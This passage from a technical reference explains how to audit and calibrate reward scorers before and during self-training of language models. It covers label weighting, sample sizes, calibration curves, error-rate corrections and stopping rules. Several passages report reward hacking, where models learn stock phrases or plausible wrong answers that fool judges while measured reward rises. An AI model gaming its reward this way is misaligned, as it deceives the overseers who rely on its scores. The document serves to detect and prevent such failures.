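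This design has two gaps. First, the loop runs only proposals with high predicted gains, so it can discover overrated ideas but seldom underrated ones. Running a few randomly chosen proposals as well would help reveal the underrated ones. Second, the loop creates extra practice situations for the proposer by listing earlier proposals with their predicted gains, as if those gains had been measured. These predictions do not enter the predictor's own records, but an overestimate can still teach the proposer to build on an idea that does not work.

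The approach requires a slow but trustworthy measurement. For mathematics or code, this could be a careful proof check or a larger test suite. For open-ended writing, the closest equivalent is human judgment of the candidates that currently score highest.

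## Testing and calibrating a reward before training on it

Adjusting a threshold, limiting N and correcting a scorer all require some candidates of known quality. A developer can collect gold labels for them before the first round, when a bad reward has not yet changed the model:

1. Sample candidates from the current proposer at the temperature and N that the loop will use. Error rates depend on which model wrote the candidates, and a pool of four per prompt contains few of the extreme scores found in a pool of 64.
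2. Label some survivors, some top-scored candidates and some rejected ones. Survivors show what the training data will contain, top scores show what selection favours, and rejected candidates show which correct answers the filter loses.
3. Weight the labels back to the full pool, since survivors are overrepresented among them.
4. Split the labels by prompt, fit the relation between score and quality on one part, and test it on the other. A fitted relation looks too good on the labels that shaped it.
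5. Choose the threshold and N on the fitting part and check both on the test part.
6. Decide whether to train.
7. Repeat the audit with fresh candidates during training, because the proposer changes.

Only the test part is an audit set in the strict sense, because the other part influences what the loop keeps.

### Drawing and weighting the labels

Suppose a proposer writes 64 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts and the filter keeps 6,400 of the 64,000. The developer labels 200 random survivors and 200 random rejected candidates:

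| Group | Candidates | Labelled | Correct | Candidates per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 6,400 | 200 | 170 | 32 |
| Rejected | 57,600 | 200 | 4 | 288 |

Each labeled survivor stands for 32 survivors, and each labeled reject stands for 288 rejects. The pool therefore contains about 5,440 correct candidates that survived and 1,152 that were rejected, which gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 1.7%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 13%.

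Horvitz-Thompson weighting divides each observation by its chance of entering the sample. Cai and colleagues use it when they send a random fraction of rejected answers to a second checker, and smooth the estimate over recent training steps.

The TPR is uncertain because it depends on only four correct rejected candidates. A 95% interval for the share of rejected candidates that are correct runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the TPR could be anywhere from 65% to 94%. Labelling more candidates just below the threshold would reduce this uncertainty, as long as they form a separate group with its own weight. The top-scored candidate for each prompt can form another group, but each candidate should belong to only one group so that none counts twice.

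Human graders should not see the reward's scores. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks a model judge against human labels but acknowledges that its labelling form showed graders the judge's verdict, which biases them towards agreeing with it.

A random sample also misses errors that the proposer has not yet learned to trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate of a Llama-3-70B judge to 81%. A developer should also score deliberately bad candidates, such as an empty answer, a single punctuation mark or a confident opening with no solution. The developer should exclude these candidates from the weighted estimates because the proposer did not write them.

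### How many labels an audit needs

In the example, 170 of 200 audited survivors are correct, or 85%. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

so the true share is probably between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Ruling out rare false passes takes far more. If none of n wrong candidates passes, the FPR can still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because a checker with that FPR would produce no false pass in about 5% of such samples. The last column below applies this upper limit to a prompt that the proposer cannot solve:

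| Wrong candidates checked, none passing | Upper limit on FPR | Chance that at least one of 64 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 3,700 | 0.08% | 5% |

A clean result on 300 wrong candidates is therefore too loose for N = 64. Keeping the chance of any false pass below 5% requires

FPR < 1 − 0.95^(1/64) ≈ 0.0008

and establishing that takes about 3,700 wrong candidates without a false pass. If one of them passes, the requirement rises to about 5,900.

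Experts only have to read the candidates that passed and a sample of the rest, because every false pass is among those that passed. If 2% of 4,000 candidates for hard prompts are correct, a checker with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 passes about 72 correct ones plus any false passes. The sample only has to confirm that nearly all the rejected candidates are wrong.

#### Errors that cluster by prompt

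These counts assume that each candidate is an independent test of the checker. Candidates for the same prompt share an answer key, often a format, and sometimes a mistake, so eight misjudged candidates may be one error seen eight times. The usual adjustment is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of labels = number of labels / design effect

where m is the number of labelled candidates per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

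Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated the correlation ρ at 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56) from 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to mathematics problems. The design effect is therefore 4.7, and eight answers carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A developer who labels candidates in groups of eight would need about 17,500 labels instead of 3,700. Labeling one candidate per prompt keeps the number at 3,700 but requires 3,700 prompts.

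The figure of 0.53 doesn't apply directly to false passes. Xin notes that some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between prompts, and the correlation varied from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for answers with square roots. The figure also pools errors on correct and wrong answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends computing the design effect separately for the two groups, because pooling can make a difference between them look like correlation within a prompt.

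Clustering widens a confidence interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), so a design effect of 4.7 makes the interval 2.2 times as wide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar distortion in ordinary benchmarks. On a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

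For rare failures, the effective number of labels is only a rough guide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate. The paper discusses a safety test in which Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt from its Claude 2 model and found a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The failure rate per response is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many responses were harmful.

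Counting whole prompts avoids having to estimate ρ. If none of 59 randomly chosen unsolvable prompts yields a false pass among 64 candidates each, the share of such prompts with any false pass is below 5% at 95% confidence. The test takes about 3,800 candidates, and the bound holds regardless of how errors cluster within a prompt. The test supports only a much weaker claim about the FPR itself.

### Turning scores into probabilities

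Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to scores and gold labels:

probability of being correct = σ(a × score + b)

Suppose 30 of 100 labelled candidates with a score of 1 are correct, and 70 of 100 with a score of 3. The curve passes through both points if a is about 0.85 and b is about −1.69. An 80% chance of being correct then corresponds to a score of about 3.6. A few hundred labels may be enough to fit the curve, since it has only two parameters. But the curve also gives a candidate with a score of 5 a 93% chance of being correct, even though the developer has no labels at that score.

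Isotonic regression assumes only that quality never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a particular curve. Where the labels violate this assumption, it merges neighbouring groups and gives them their average. For example, if four equal-sized groups, ordered from lowest to highest score, are 20%, 50%, 70% and 40% correct, isotonic regression changes these values to 20%, 50%, 55% and 55%.

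The merging removes noise, but here it may also hide a real failure. Best-of-N draws mostly from the top group, where 40% of candidates are correct but the fitted value is 55%. A Platt curve with a positive slope cannot show accuracy falling as the score rises either, so a developer should look at the raw labels of the top-scored candidates before fitting anything. Isotonic regression also needs more labels than Platt scaling because it estimates more values. In the experiment on judge feedback, Liu fitted it to the ten most recent judgments, which are far too few for a reliable curve.

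Selection can make either fit inaccurate even when the proposer stays the same. For a single prompt, winning depends only on the scores, so winners with a score of 3 are as likely to be correct as other candidates with that score. This can fail when prompts are pooled, because selection changes the mix of prompts at each score. Most candidates with a score of 3 may come from easy prompts, but best-of-N takes one winner from every prompt, so hard prompts count for more among the winners. Labelling winners separately shows how their accuracy at a given score differs from that of all candidates.

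The fitted Platt curve also becomes inaccurate when the proposer changes. If only the overall share of correct candidates changes, adding the natural log of the ratio of new odds to old odds to b corrects the curve. In the earlier example, where harder prompts lower the odds from 1:1 to 1:4, b falls by 1.39. If the proposer has learned to write wrong answers that score higher, the slope changes too, and measuring that change requires new labels.

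### Correcting a measured pass rate

A checker's pass rate is a biased estimate of the share of candidates that are correct. In 1978, the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges. The pass rate combines correct and false passes:

pass rate = share correct × TPR + (1 − share correct) × FPR

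Solving for the share correct gives

share correct = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If 26% of candidates pass, and the true positive rate is 0.9 and the false positive rate is 0.1, then (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 20% of candidates are correct. The backward correction that Cai and colleagues use in training applies the same formula to a single verdict. Gupta and Joshi report another study that estimated reward models' error rates on labelled data and adjusted training to correct for them, with gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

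*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the error rates. In simulations with 200 labels, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, this 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected pass rate almost never did. On human preference data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

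To narrow the interval for a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues recommend this ratio:

wrong candidates labelled / correct candidates labelled ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

In the example the ratio is about 2.8, so 200 labels should cover about 148 wrong candidates and 52 correct ones.

The correction divides by J, so it can magnify small errors in the estimated rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled items in each arm of an experiment, the corrected difference could be narrowed only to between −14.6 and +19.7 points.

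*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a judge's report of no failures puts no upper limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently labelled some cases.

Clustering affects these intervals too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a model's judgments of whether pairs of review comments are similar. To compute the interval, it repeatedly resamples whole papers and redraws the model's error rates. A self-training loop can use the same method, resampling whole prompts instead of papers.

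#### When the error rates belong to another model

The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the share of correct candidates changes, provided the TPR and FPR do not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this condition by having two judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives each judge's J on each model's answers:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
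|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In the harder of these two cases, applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confidently negative estimate when the true difference was positive. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing any labels.

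The same reversal can happen between rounds of a loop. Suppose the proposer is right 50% of the time in round one, and the checker has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. By round three, the proposer's accuracy has fallen to 45%. The TPR is still 0.9, but the FPR has risen to 0.3 because the proposer's mistakes have become more plausible. The pass rate therefore rises from 50% to 57%. A developer who still used the round-one TPR and FPR would estimate accuracy at 59% and wrongly conclude that the proposer had improved.

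### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average by correcting a scorer's verdicts with a random sample of gold labels:

estimate = average verdict on all candidates + average of (gold label − verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose a judge passes 26% of 10,000 candidates. Among 200 random ones with gold labels, it passes 25%, but only 19% are correct. The estimate is 26 + (19 − 25) = 20%. A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the verdicts count:

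estimate = average gold label + λ × (average verdict on all candidates − average verdict on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The developer chooses the λ that minimizes the variance.

For a true share of 20%, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the formulas imply these 95% margins with 200 random labels and 10,000 verdicts:

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
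|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 5.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.3 |
| PPI | 4.4 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 3.8 |

A judge's verdicts save few labels unless the judge is good. Lee and colleagues' analysis considers a case where half of the answers are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. In that case, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using gold labels alone only when the judge's Youden's J exceeds about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

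PPI assumes that the labelled candidates are a random sample of the pool, or are weighted to match one. Labels taken only from survivors, or from an earlier round, break this assumption. In this example, labels collected when half of the candidates were correct give an average correction of zero, so PPI estimates 26% after accuracy falls to 20%. Rogan-Gladen would give the right answer here because the error rates stayed the same. If the error rates change, PPI with fresh labels is safer.

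Neither method helps much in estimating how many of the candidates that pass a checker are correct, because the checker gives them all the same verdict. That estimate requires gold labels or a different scorer.

### Thresholds with a conformal guarantee

A conformal threshold limits how often wrong candidates pass, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Suppose a developer has the scores of 99 wrong candidates and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest. If a new wrong candidate comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps that the 99 scores create. Five of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the new candidate has a 5% chance of passing.

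This probability is an average over possible sets of 99 labels, and a particular threshold may do worse. With n labelled wrong candidates, the lowest FPR limit one can set is 1/(n + 1). Limiting the FPR to 0.08% therefore requires at least 1,250 of them and a threshold at their highest score. The earlier figure of 3,700 is larger because that many candidates are needed for 95% confidence in the particular checker.

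Even with a low false positive rate, most candidates that pass can be wrong if few candidates are correct. The guarantee also applies to only one wrong candidate at a time, so it doesn't hold when the loop selects from many. If a proposer writes 64 wrong candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 96% of the time. The developer can instead take the highest score among the 64 candidates on each of 99 unsolvable prompts and set the threshold to the fifth-highest of these maxima. On a new unsolvable prompt, the probability of any false pass is then 5%, even if errors cluster within prompts.

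That guarantee still requires the same proposer, the same N and similar prompts, so it no longer holds once training has changed the proposer.

### Setting the threshold and N

A developer who wants 85% of the candidates that pass the filter to be correct can choose the lowest threshold that reaches 85% on the fitting labels, then check it on the test labels. If the threshold falls short on the test labels, the developer needs new ones for the next attempt, because repeatedly adjusting the threshold against the same labels would fit it to them.

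Gui and colleagues use the same split to choose a limit on N, then swap the halves. Platt scaling does not change which candidate best-of-N selects, but isotonic regression can create ties among the top candidates, so best-of-N should rank by the raw scores.

Gui and colleagues also suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each value. If errors are independent of quality, a line that falls more and more steeply indicates light-tailed errors, while a line that flattens indicates heavy-tailed errors, which eventually make increasing N harmful.

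Sometimes no threshold reaches the target. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Training on votes weighted by the verifier's verdicts beat plain majority-vote training for all 15 pairs of model and benchmark, but using the verdicts as a strict filter did harm.

### When to start and when to stop

The conditions below are this reference's synthesis of separate findings. Studies have tested parts of them, but not the whole set:

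| Condition for starting | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval for J is above zero, on all prompts and on hard prompts alone | Rad and colleagues tested the sign of J in training with random errors, but not as a rule for separate groups of prompts |
| True quality at the chosen N is no lower than at smaller N, on labels that did not influence the choice | Gui and colleagues tested limits on N for selection, but not for training |
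| Deliberately bad candidates fail | Gupta and Joshi report that training a judge to reject such inputs prevented all eight collapses in one experiment |
| False passes occur on fewer than 5% of prompts that the proposer cannot solve | Untested, and the 5% is a choice |

A positive J is only a minimum requirement. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are not general limits, because they come from one study and accuracy depends on how many candidates are correct. If only the last condition fails, the developer can leave out the prompts where it fails or draw fewer candidates for them.

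| Condition for stopping | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reward rises while gold accuracy on a fixed audit set falls | Rentschler and Roberts observed this during a collapse, but did not test a stopping rule |
| The share of correct survivors drops by more than the audit's margin of error | Untested as a rule |
| A phrase or format spreads among survivors and often accompanies wrong answers | Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent without access to the judge's scores flagged all six exploited runs in one study |

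After stopping training, the developer should return to the last checkpoint that passed the audit, because correcting the reward does not remove what the proposer has learned. In experiments by Gupta and Joshi, a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. When it was used every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and the model still produced the text that triggered the error.

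Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting audits at the start and end of training, but these may be too far apart to prevent damage. In a majority-vote run they cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. In another study, which did not use reinforcement learning, a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A reasonable schedule is to audit after every round, or every few dozen steps in online training, until several audits agree.

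Small audits often miss moderate declines. With 200 labels per audit, a test at 95% confidence detects a drop from 85% to 75% in the share of surviving candidates that are correct about 70% of the time, and a drop to 80% only about a quarter of the time. Miller recommends comparing models on the same questions. If results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, reusing the same prompts halves the variance of the difference. Each audit still needs new candidates and new gold labels.

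### Costly labels and disagreeing experts

If experts are expensive, their time is best spent labeling candidates that pass the filter and cases where two scorers disagree, with weights to correct for this selection. Targeted labels can also improve training. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which true answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the method selected those problems deliberately, but not when it selected them at random.

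Adding more model judges is a poor substitute for using experts. A study cited by Gupta and Joshi found that a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as two independent votes. A slower but reliable test, such as a formal proof check, can supply the labels for a sample where one exists. If a developer can get only 50 labels, a result of 85% correct has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In that case, it is safer to use a small N, a single round and a strict comparison with the original model than to do a long run.

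Experts also make mistakes, which carry over into the audit. If two experts agree on 80% of candidates and err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 11% of the time. If 85% of survivors were correct, one such expert would label only about 77% of them correct. The same expert could not establish an FPR below 0.08%, because correct answers they mislabelled would be counted as false passes. A second expert should therefore review every apparent false pass and a random sample of the other labels.

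If experts still disagree after discussing a case, there may be no single correct label. The developer can instead calibrate the score against the share of experts who accept a candidate, so that a candidate accepted by seven of ten experts has a target score of 0.7. A cautious developer would train only on candidates that a large majority accepts, and check that this filter does not remove a legitimate point of view.

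Disagreement can also show that the grading instructions are wrong. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a strong judge applied a written rubric without the growing errors that a weaker judge made. Yet judges who did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. Better calibration to the rubric would not have fixed this, so some gold labels should come from experts who judge the answer as a whole.
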